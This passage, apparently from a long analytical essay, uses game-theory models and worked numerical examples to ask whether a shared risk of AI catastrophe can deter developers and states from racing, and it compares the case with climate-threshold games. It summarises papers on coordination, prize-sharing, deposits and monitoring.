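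A player who crosses alone could also receive a prize. A prize of 5 doesn't change the players' choices, because crossing alone then brings −10, which is still worse than the −6 from holding back together. A prize of 12 brings −3, so a player who expects the other to hold back will cross. Any prize above 9, the difference between 15 and 6, has this effect. Crossing is then better for each player whatever the other does, yet both would rather hold back together (−6) than cross together (−15). This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, although the catastrophe is as certain and as severe as before.

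In the full chip game with ten players, the prize would have to exceed €9.75, the difference between €12.50 and €2.75.

### A running example for AI

Crossing the threshold in the climate game always brings catastrophe, but a dangerous AI system might turn out well for whoever builds it. An AI example therefore needs a probability of catastrophe. The example below is hypothetical, and its numbers are not estimates.

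Two developers each decide whether to cross. If neither does, neither gains or loses. If one crosses and keeps control, it gains *W* = 10 and its rival loses *L* = 10. If the system causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability *p*, each loses *D* = 90. If both cross, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first system matters, so the risk is still *p*.

A developer that crosses alone can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. If it holds back while its rival does the same, it gets 0. Restraint is therefore the best reply to restraint only if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to

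*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Here the dividing line is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. The table gives a developer's expected payoff on either side of it.

| What happens | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| It crosses alone | +5 | −10 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Both cross | −4.5 | −18 |
| It holds back alone | −14 | −26 |

At 5%, each developer does better by crossing whatever its rival does, but both would prefer the payoff of 0 from both holding back to the −4.5 from both crossing, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a developer does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back and by crossing if it expects its rival to cross, so they are in a coordination game.

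The condition does not include the loser's loss, *L*, or the odds of winning. It concerns what a developer should do when its rival holds back, and a developer loses only if its rival crosses. The omission is surprising because so much of the case for racing is about how terrible it would be to lose.

*L* does affect how much the developers must trust each other. At *p* = 20%, holding back is worthwhile if a developer thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers states that regard being at a rival's mercy as no better than extinction, which would make *L* as large as *D*. With *L* = 90, the game would still be a coordination game, but a much more fragile one, because a developer would have to be at least 80% sure that its rival would hold back.

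A small *L* can also remove the dilemma, at least for the two developers. If losing reduced a developer's payoff by only 2, perhaps because the winner shared most of the benefits, and the risk were below about 4%, both would prefer racing over joint restraint.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the same condition from a model built the same way. It responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued that mutual deterrence cannot work for AI unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold is 50% only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is nine times worse, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times worse, to 1%. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement with China should be possible by the developers' own estimates.

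The prisoner's dilemma is indeed not a given, but the numbers support that conclusion less firmly than it suggests. At nine times worse, a 10% risk is exactly at the threshold. A chief executive's 10% estimate also covers AI as a whole, whereas the condition depends on the risk from the system that the executive's own company would build, which the executive may well think is safer.

The size of *W* is also open to dispute. One reader objected that building superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who believed this might value winning almost as highly as they feared catastrophe, which would push the line towards 50%. Heads of government probably don't reason this way yet, but the head of an AI company might.

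Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma", because the prize and the danger grow together. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They say this would require the system's abilities to advance too fast for rivals to keep up or intervene in time, and far enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Such an advance would also leave little time to work out how to control the system, and would make losing control far more destructive. They also warn that a rival might attack before the project finished, and that whoever controlled the system might seize power at home.

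In the running example, a slow advance might bring *W* = 2 with a 3% risk, and a sudden leap *W* = 10 with a 20% risk. Restraint is the best reply to restraint in both cases, since the slow advance's risk is above its threshold of 2/92, or about 2%. A prisoner's dilemma needs the large prize to come with the small risk. Katzke and Futerman make that combination look less likely, but they don't rule it out, because they take no position on how probable loss of control is. They show that *p* tends to rise with *W*, but restraint is the best reply to restraint only if *p* rises far enough.

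(The payoff table in their paper gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to one that defects alone. This looks like a slip, because their argument requires the reverse.)

*Why AGI is not like climate change* comes to the opposite conclusion because it assumes that the prize keeps its value. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most or all intellectual work.) The essay argues that problems such as overfishing get easier with time because there is less left for a cheat to catch, repeated dealings let others punish the cheat, and everyone can see the damage. But AI capability does not run out with use, and a first mover may build on its lead. Whoever reaches AGI first may also end the game in a single round. Outsiders can hardly see how far ahead a rival is, or how badly its safety work is going.

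Yet the essay also concedes that racing alone benefits the racer only if it keeps control of what it builds. If racing makes keeping control unlikely, the essay says, the game starts to become a stag hunt. So it disagrees with the stag-hunt essay about what value the racers believe *p* has, and hardly at all about how the game works.

### If somebody is certain to build it

In the running example, two developers that both hold back can keep AI below the danger point. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) instead assume that one of two countries is certain to build AGI. Each country chooses only whether to keep a baseline pace or to go faster and put less effort into reducing risk.

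The country that arrives first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller positive amount, *B*. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

When the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds *c* and a coordination game if it is less than *c*. For example, if *A* is 30, *B* is 10 and *x* is 0.2, accelerating adds 30 percentage points to the chance of getting 20 more, which is worth 6. The game is then a coordination game only if the shared cost, *c*, is above 6.

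The loser's payoff dropped out of the running example, but it matters here because a country that holds back no longer stops its rival from winning. Even if both countries are careful, one of them will lose. So whether the fear of losing can create a prisoner's dilemma by itself depends on whether joint restraint would prevent AGI or only slow it down. People who call AGI inevitable and people who want to ban it are assuming different games, and could agree on every payoff and still disagree about what to do.

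Abraham and colleagues also let the countries play over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI and end the game. Until then, each country earns a return on the AI it already has. This gives a way to check the claim that AI, unlike climate, does not get easier with time. If both countries must choose one pace and keep to it, joint caution is stable when

(*q*/(1 − *q*)) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*,

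where *q* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, *C* is a country's interim return per round when both are careful, and *F* is its return when it accelerates alone.

With the same numbers as before and *c* = 2, the term in square brackets is 4, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the payoff from caution needs to be only 0.44 higher per round for caution to be stable. At 50%, it needs to be 4 higher. Caution is therefore easier to sustain when the wait for AGI is likely to be long, since a short wait makes the game much like a single round.

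It is hard to make the payoff for caution higher than the payoff for speeding up alone. A developer that speeds up alone will usually attract customers and investors, so *F* is probably higher than *C*. Caution is easier to sustain if each country can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating permanently. In that case, if AGI is a long way off, mutual caution only has to give both countries a higher payoff in the meantime than mutual rushing would. But a country can only respond to acceleration it can detect, and some developers may not think that AGI is a long way off.

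Other assumptions make repetition less helpful. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Repeated play, the prospect of AI "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

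### Pausing without giving up the prize

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state that wins does so safely. They base the assumed 15% on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

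A pausing state can still win in this model. If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of reaching superintelligence first, with no risk of catastrophe. A pause therefore works like a delay for safety checks, after which one of the two gets superintelligence. This makes pausing easier to accept than a permanent ban, at least for a state that wants its own superintelligence.

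The outcome falls into one of four "worlds", depending on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be.

- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe is so costly that both states pause.
- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

Formulas in the paper's appendix give the following boundaries between the worlds for two equally capable states. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The costs are multiples of the value of a safe win.

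| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty about who would win | Cost above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Equal states are in the Trust world when the severity of catastrophe is between the two thresholds in a row. The running example is also in the Trust world. Its catastrophe is 80 below losing and its win is 20 above, so the severity is 4 on this scale, between the first row's 1.6 and 8.9. The simpler condition gives the same result because the assumed risk of 15% is above the example's 10% line. Subversion can arise only between unequal states and, under the first row's conditions, only if the leader would win at least 79% of the time when both made the same choice.

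More uncertainty about who would win the race makes pausing easier to sustain, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage when the outcome is close to random. The Magdeburg students were uncertain about where the danger lay, and that uncertainty had the opposite effect.

Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a moratorium now, but believe that it is growing. They cite open letters by scientists, opinion polls and the government safety institutes set up since 2023 as signs that people see loss of control as more harmful than they used to. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Their evidence does not cover the perceived value of winning, which may have risen as well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Donald Trump in September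 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the harm from catastrophe and the prize for winning had both doubled, the states would be no closer to a pause.

### How much would the winner win?

The payoff for winning can determine whether racing is the dominant choice. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the mutual-racing payoff from 2 to 1 to account for the risk of catastrophe, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Racing stops being the dominant choice only when they also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which they do because they doubt that the winner would gain as much as people expect.

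Even then, a state whose rival holds back is indifferent between racing and restraint. The tie arises because the payoffs include the danger of catastrophe only where both states race. A state that races alone could also lose control of its system, though it might be under less pressure to hurry. Counting that risk would bring its payoff below 3 and make restraint the better reply. The numbers are meant only as a ranking, so the tie is weak evidence of how strong the argument is.

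The dispute is whether the winner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He expects AI to take over the work of improving AI, so that each generation builds the next one faster. A lead of a few months could then become permanent.

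Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be enough for dominance. A very advanced system might dominate today's systems without dominating one only slightly behind it. In their illustration, a state might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. They give several reasons why such a large gap would be hard to open.

Catching up may be easier than leading. If each further improvement takes more computing power than the last, the leader slows down. Meanwhile, a follower can train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to the public. A follower could also steal the leader's model. On a five-level cybersecurity scale whose top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers, one estimate put AI companies at about level two or three in 2025. A state that expected to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

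Turning AI into military power takes time as well. An army needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and factories cannot produce them as fast as software improves. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fearon argues more generally that even a country with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. It would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a perfect defence against them, and it could not test either plan under real conditions. The rival could meanwhile use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

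These arguments cast more doubt on a military prize than on a commercial one, since a company can take its competitors' customers without defeating a nuclear deterrent. Fearon's argument also depends on the defender's countermeasures working against an opponent much cleverer than any human planner. Rendall and colleagues think people may be no better able to judge this than gorillas would be to work out how humans might defeat them.

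An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is the main reason to expect a decisive lead despite theft and imitation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make everyone, including the leader, more likely to lose control. Their argument is much the same as Katzke and Futerman's and has the same weakness. If they are right, the leader is less likely to get the prize, but someone who is confident of controlling the system has no reason to accept the argument.

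Aschenbrenner argues, conversely, that a healthy lead would reduce the danger because the leader could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes that China would not attack first and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety.

Theft and imitation can change the game just by shortening the time the winner enjoys the prize. Suppose a lead is worth 1 for every month it lasts. A ten-month lead gives *W* = 10 and puts the line at 10%. If a rival catches up after three months, *W* falls to 3 and the line to about 3%. At a risk of 5%, this drop turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

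Gradual progress makes the prize for each step smaller, but this does not help if the risk shrinks equally. That can happen when developers don't know where the danger point is, because each small step then carries a small chance of crossing it. Suppose the first developer to take a step gains 1 at its rival's expense, with a 0.5% risk of the full catastrophe. The step is worth taking if the risk is below 1/91, or about 1.1%, so each developer has a reason to take it whatever the other does. After twenty such steps, each has won about as often as it has lost, and they have run a total risk of about 9.5%. The Magdeburg students who did not know the danger point faced the same problem, since one more chip never improved the odds enough to be worth buying.

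Behaviour depends on the prize that people believe exists. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state could attack its rival because it fears the rival will gain a decisive lead, even if such a lead is technically impossible.

Governments have not acted as though they were sure that the first to reach superintelligence takes everything. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States loosened its export controls to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which are used for advanced AI, to China under certain conditions. They also see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. However, a government could firmly believe that the winner takes everything and still give in to chip companies.

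There may also be no prize for crossing first. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly in a company's own interest, however hard companies are racing. In the running example, at a 20% risk, a developer that crosses alone expects to end up 10 worse off than if it had not crossed.

### Prizes in the real climate

Some countries may also gain from warming, at least for a while. Canada and Russia could get longer growing seasons and more ice-free shipping in the Arctic. In the two-player climate game, a player who gains more than 9 from crossing will cross even if the other holds back, and the other then has no reason to keep paying. A country that gained enough from warming would therefore break up cooperation in the climate game too.

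But such a country gains from warming whoever causes it. Russia's growing season does not depend on whether the carbon dioxide came from Russia or India, so Russia gains nothing by emitting first and need not fear that India will. The benefits also come mostly from moderate warming. Past the danger point, even a cold country would suffer from the collapse of its trading partners.

The closer match for AI is again solar geoengineering, which one country could use alone to cool the planet. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny reflective droplets. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Many estimates put the cost of a deliberate programme at billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, which several states could afford. A country facing deadly heat might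 gain a great deal, while another might lose some of the rain its farmers rely on. In the running example, the first country would collect *W* and impose *L* on the second.

However, cooling the planet would not give a state power over its rivals. Other countries could see the aircraft and respond by threatening the state or releasing warming gases. The droplets fall out of the air within a couple of years, so the state could also reverse the cooling, although stopping suddenly after decades would cause rapid warming. A second country that wanted the same temperature would gladly let the first one pay for it. Two countries might disagree over how much to cool the planet, but neither would need to rush to do it before the other.

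## Check whether a shared catastrophe deters

A catastrophe that would hit everyone deters a developer only if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. If a rival will cross anyway, and the danger is the same whoever crosses, even a far worse catastrophe gives the developer no reason to hold back.

### A rival that will cross anyway

In the running example at *p* = 20%, a developer whose rival is certain to cross expects −18 if it joins and −26 if it abstains. Both figures include the same expected loss from catastrophe, *pD*, which is 20% of 90, or 18, so the difference of 8 comes entirely from the race. If there is no catastrophe, abstaining loses 10, while joining brings an even chance of gaining or losing 10. Joining is therefore worth 10 more on average in the 80% of cases without a catastrophe, and makes no difference in the other 20%.

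Doubling *D* makes both options worse by the same amount.

| The rival | The developer | *D* = 90 | *D* = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses | Crosses too | −18 | −36 |
| Crosses | Holds back | −26 | −44 |
| Holds back | Crosses alone | −10 | −28 |
| Holds back | Holds back too | 0 | 0 |

In general, joining a rival that is sure to cross gains a developer

(1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2,

and *D* has dropped out. A higher *p* does reduce the gain, because a race that ends in catastrophe has no winner, but the gain reaches zero only when catastrophe is certain.

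The lower half of the table shows when *D* still matters. Crossing alone becomes much worse when *D* doubles, so a developer that thinks its rival might hold back has more reason to do the same. It must be at least 44% sure that its rival will hold back when *D* = 90, but only 22% sure when *D* = 180. A worse catastrophe has no effect on a developer that is certain its rival will cross.

The climate game has the same feature. If nobody else in the Magdeburg experiment gives anything, one student's twenty chips cannot prevent the €15 loss, and could not prevent a €1,500 loss either. Everyone giving zero therefore remains an equilibrium however bad the catastrophe is.

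AI competition differs because a winner's prize can also remove the good equilibrium. In the running example at *p* = 20% and *D* = 90, a prize above 22.5 makes crossing the better choice even if the rival holds back, so racing is the only equilibrium. A worse catastrophe could restore the good equilibrium, but with a prize of 30, *D* would have to exceed 120.

The shared cost *c* cancels in the same way in Abraham and colleagues' model. Once one country accelerates, both bear *c* whatever the other does, so *c* can deter a country only if its rival stays at the baseline pace.

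### What waiting is worth

Economists who study investment have long argued that danger should make people wait. Suppose a company can build a factory for 100, and the factory is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40. Building now brings an average profit of 10. If the company can wait a year and find out which it will be, it will build only in the good case, which gives it a 50% chance of making 80, or 40 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 30 more than building now. If the bad factory were worth nothing, building now would lose 10 on average and waiting would still be worth 40, so the larger possible loss raises the gain from waiting to 50.

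Waiting is worth nothing if a rival would take the whole market during the year, so the first company would build at once for its average profit of 10. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models how much earlier a developer releases an AI system when it has a rival, if the system improves with development time. Suppose the system closes the gap to its best possible quality at a rate of 0.5 a year, the developer discounts future profits at 10% a year, and the first to release gets 70% of the market. Under Qi's formulas, a lone developer would wait about three and a half years and release at 83% of the best quality. With a rival, it would release after about seven months, at 27%.

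Competition does not always have this effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) cites Weeds (2002), who found that two firms may both delay if the technology is uncertain enough. An ordinary company also never has to take a losing bet. If building the factory now would lose 10 on average, the company can leave the market to its rival and lose nothing.

Staying out does not protect a country from a shared catastrophe. In Tan's model, a failed system harms the country that waited as much as the one that deployed it.

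### Deploying at an expected loss

In Tan's model, two countries can each deploy AGI. The longer they research before deploying, the higher the chance that it is safe. At a learning rate of 0.5 a year, for example, that chance would be 39% after one year, 78% after three and 92% after five. But the first country to deploy ends the game for both.

Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *S* the share of its value that goes to the country that came second. The two countries then expect

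- first: (1 − *p*)(1 − *S*)*V* − *pD* − *I*
- second: (1 − *p*)*SV* − *pD*.

The term *pD* appears in both lines, so it cancels when they are compared. Being first is better than being second whenever *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*S*)], whatever the size of the catastrophe. The size does affect whether deploying is worthwhile in itself, because the average result is positive only if *V* exceeds (*I* + *pD*)/[(1 − *p*)(1 − *S*)].

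Suppose *p* = 20%, *D* = 90, the deployment cost is 4, and the loser gains nothing. A country does better by being first than second once AGI is worth more than 5, but deploying has a positive expected value only above 27.5. If AGI is worth 10, the country that deploys expects −14 and the other expects −18. Each would rather deploy than let the other do it, though both expect a loss. Tan calls the range between 5 and 27.5 the "suicide region". In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that firms race towards an AGI with a negative expected value once the market is large enough.

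If *D* doubles, the region runs from 5 to 50. The lower limit stays the same, so the countries deploy as early as before. The region grows because more of the systems they would deploy are now bad bets. In Tan's result, a worse catastrophe neither slows nor speeds up the race when the risks are equal.

Both countries would suffer the catastrophe, so for the two together, AGI would have to be worth 50 before deploying it made sense at *D* = 90. A country that deployed only when it expected to gain would therefore still deploy too early from their joint point of view.

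Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the nuclear version of the model with the same numbers, a strike would have to be worth 27.5, or 50 if *D* doubled. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the argument for a general audience, describing Washington and Beijing as aware of the danger but more afraid of each other.

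However, the contrast comes from what Tan assumes about the rival. A country that waits keeps the peace in the nuclear case but comes second in the AGI case, because its rival deploys. If a nuclear rival were certain to start a war that destroyed both sides, *D* would cancel in the nuclear case too. And if an AGI rival were willing to wait, a country would choose between −14 for deploying and 0 for waiting. The suicide region is therefore a trap only for countries that expect each other to deploy, much like the bad equilibrium of a coordination game.

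Tan answers that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival accelerates by default. That may fairly describe 2026, but it is a belief about the rival that the model assumes. Tan also leaves the exact timing of each country's deployment to later work, so the model compares payoffs at the moment of deployment without calculating the value of waiting.

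### Sharing the prize or charging for the danger

According to Tan, two changes to the payoffs would close the region. One is to give the loser a larger share of the prize. The table shows the effect with the same numbers (*p* = 20%, *D* = 90, a cost of 4).

| Loser's share of the prize | Being first beats being second above | Deploying has a positive expected value above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 27.5 |
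| 20% | 8.3 | 34.4 |
| 40% | 25 | 45.8 |
| 45% | 50 | 50 |

The region closes when the loser's share of the prize reaches *pD*/(*I* + 2*pD*), which is 45% here. At that share, the countries also deploy only when deploying benefits them jointly. The required share rises towards one half as the catastrophe gets worse, reaching about 47% at *D* = 180. Most of the benefit of sharing comes as the share approaches the required level. Giving the loser a fifth of the prize, which would already be an extraordinary concession, barely moves the first threshold.

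The best-known scheme of this kind is the windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* argues that such a clause would make losing less harmful to a company and so encourage companies to develop AI more safely. But the donations would go to good causes, so they would help a losing company only if it was among the beneficiaries. Money is also easier to share than the rest of the prize. It is hard to see how a country could give its rival 45% of a decisive military advantage, or why the rival would believe a promise to do so.

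The other change is to charge whoever deploys an unsafe system. Only the first country pays, so the charge does not cancel. If nothing goes to the loser, making the countries deploy only when they benefit jointly takes a charge of 2*D*, or 180 in the example. Even then, a country would deploy an AGI worth 50 despite expecting to lose 18 itself, counting the charge, because it would also lose 18 by coming second.

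Nobody could collect such a charge after human extinction, so Tan proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not an accident followed. The formula that gives 180 assumes that they pay only if the system turns out to be unsafe. In the example, a forfeit of 36 would have the same effect if every uncertified deployment triggered it.

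No player could put up either amount if *D* stands for the end of civilisation. Tan accepts this and recommends the deposit mainly for disasters that people would survive, adding that a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat. A country might also treat the deposit as a fair price for dominance, which is why Tan wants to combine it with prize-sharing. The United States and China also have no authority above them to hold their deposits. A government could hold deposits from companies in its own country, but Qi finds that even a tax equal to the harm would not stop firms from releasing too early, because the first to release would still win the larger share of the market.

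### Whether an accident would help

Tan doubts the common hope that a limited disaster will frighten developers into cooperating. Tan's examples include a trading system crashing the markets, a grid controller cutting power to hospitals, and terrorists making a new pathogen with an open model. Any of these might persuade governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But if *D* cancels, a higher estimate of *D* changes nothing unless the disaster also leads governments to adopt deposits or prize-sharing.

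An accident could also change a country's estimate of *p*, the chance of catastrophe, which does not cancel completely when comparing being first with being second. If a country in Tan's model raised its estimate from 20% to 50%, AGI would have to be worth 8 instead of 5 before being first was better. The effect is small, and Tan is right that it would not stop a race for a large prize.

The effect is much larger for developers that still think their rivals might hold back. In the running example, raising *p* from 5% to 20% turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. An accident that everyone sees might also give each developer reason to think its rivals have become more cautious, which would matter even if nobody's estimate of the danger changed. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 suggests that an accident can briefly slow a developer, but it is weak evidence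 about a longer pause, which would put more of the prize at stake.

### If holding back changes the risk

The cancellation requires *p* to be the same whatever a developer does, so it fails if a second dangerous system adds its own risk. Suppose each system independently has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe. Two systems then bring the risk to 36%, and a developer that joins its rival expects −32.4, compared with −26 for abstaining. With *D* doubled, the gap widens from 6.4 to 20.8. In this version, a developer should hold back even if its rival is certain to cross, as long as *pD* is greater than *L*. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise notes, in a reply to a reader, that if a loser's uncontrolled AI can also cause doom, pausing can become the best choice whatever the other side does.

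It also fails if a developer that holds back might still finish first with a safer system, as Roussel and colleagues assume. In their case of two equal states with little uncertainty about who would win, a state that pauses while its rival races still has about an 18% chance of winning, and its own system would be safe. Pausing alone therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. That reduction is worth the lost chance of winning only if the catastrophe is very bad, which is why the catastrophe had to be 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good before it deterred a state from racing against a rival that kept racing.

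A developer with a long lead could reduce the risk far more. In simulations reported in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for twelve months to do safety research, and to 27% if both do. These figures assume that the first system to arrive ends the danger from later ones. If the follower's project still carries its own risk, the chance is 79% even after a joint pause of 24 months, compared with 7% under that assumption. The leader's restraint therefore greatly reduces the risk only if a safe AI can protect everyone from the next one.

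Unequal risks can also make *D* count in favour of racing. If a developer believes its own system has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance, it has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to 10% of *D*. Tan calls this the "saviour premium".

### If there is little to win

When the prize is small, *D* still cancels, but a developer has little reason to race. If *W* and *L* were both 1 in the running example, a developer that joined a rival that was sure to cross would gain only 0.8, and the training run could easily cost more than that. In Tan's model, a country that received half the prize for coming second would never pay to come first, however valuable AGI was.

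The suicide region therefore depends on the winner taking almost the whole prize, which Tan assumes. Theft, imitation and the slow production of weapons are reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive, and these doubts apply fully to Tan's result. Such obstacles would not make a catastrophe deter anyone, but they would remove much of the pressure to race that deterrence has to overcome.

### If the rival can respond

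The cancellation also assumes that a rival will cross regardless of what the developer does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, stopping is permanent, and the risk ends once both have stopped. A disaster wipes out all future profits.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends. At some level of technology, the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that level knows its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival has nothing to gain by continuing alone. Each firm therefore weighs the full danger of continuing, since stopping would end it. In one of the paper's examples, the firms go no further than about 3.5 units of progress, or about 1.7 if the risk at every level doubles.

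The result still holds if news of a stop is somewhat delayed. In another example, where a disaster would come after one unit of time on average, the firms can get stuck racing forever only if the news takes more than 15 units to arrive. Doubling the risk raises that limit to 35 units, so greater danger makes stopping easier. Doubt about whether the rival is willing to stop weakens the result more than delay does. When news takes two units on average, every equilibrium ends in disaster unless each firm thinks it at least 9% likely that the other is willing to stop at all.

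Assuming that stopping is permanent makes deterrence easier than it would be in practice, because a firm that has stopped cannot resume and overtake a rival that trusted it. In their September paper, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume at any time, and find that danger still deters racing. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. At intermediate risk both are, and at high risk only pacing is. They add that firms would pace themselves more readily if they also cared about the harm to society, which is equivalent to a larger *D*.

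Tan partly agrees. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival was years from AGI, a country could take the time to make its system safer. But Tan expects the country to stop waiting once the rival gets close, because a country that thought it was about to lose everything might rush out an unsafe system. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the follower has a reason to stop as well, since profits depend on how far ahead a firm is and coming second does not mean losing everything.

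## Specify who would cross first

It made no difference which student bought a chip in the Magdeburg experiment, and it makes no difference to the climate which country emits a tonne of carbon dioxide. In AI, the chance of catastrophe and how bad it is to lose may both depend on who crosses first. Developers and governments therefore often defend racing by arguing that somebody worse would otherwise win.

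### A tonne is a tonne

Carbon dioxide is fungible, meaning any tonne can stand in for any other. It spreads through the atmosphere, so a tonne from a Polish power station warms the planet as much as a tonne from a Texan one. This is why governments can let companies trade emissions. If one company can cut a tonne for €20 and another would have to spend €80, the second can pay the first €50 to make the cut in its place. Each is then €30 better off, and total emissions are the same as if the second company had made the cut itself. Offsets rest on the same principle, since a company that emits a tonne can pay someone else to remove one.

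Fungibility also lets economists measure "carbon leakage", the share of a cut that other emitters undo. If Europe taxes carbon, some steelmaking may move to countries that don't, and Europe's lower demand for coal and oil makes both cheaper for everyone else. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, pooled 25 modelling studies and found typical leakage of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. At the average rate, a country that cuts 100 tonnes reduces world emissions by 86. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, studied what companies actually did. They found that the European carbon market led French manufacturers to cut their emissions by 14% to 16%, with no evidence that they outsourced production to firms or countries outside the market.

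Leakage offsets part of an emissions cut, but each displaced tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. The harm from displaced AI development may depend on who does it. If a careful developer holds back and a careless one crosses in its place, catastrophe becomes more likely. Even if the system works, the developer that crosses may use it to dominate people whom the one that held back would have left alone. In the running example, the developer's care affects *p*, the probability of catastrophe, and its use of the system affects *L*, the loser's loss.

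### One developer's estimate

So far, both developers in the running example have had the same *p*. Now suppose one of them puts the risk from its own system at 5% and from its rival's at 20%, and is sure the rival will cross. As before, winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −90.

If the developer abstains, it has an 80% chance of losing 10 and a 20% chance of losing 90, for an expected value of −26. If it races at even odds, half the time it finishes first, with a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 90, for an expected value of 5. The other half of the time it finishes second, with an expected value of −26. Racing therefore has an expected value of −10.5. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 12.5%, so by the developer's own estimate everyone should want it to race.

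But a race leaves less time for safety work. If haste raises both risks by ten percentage points, to 15% and 30%, the developer's expected payoff is −5 from finishing first and −34 from finishing second.

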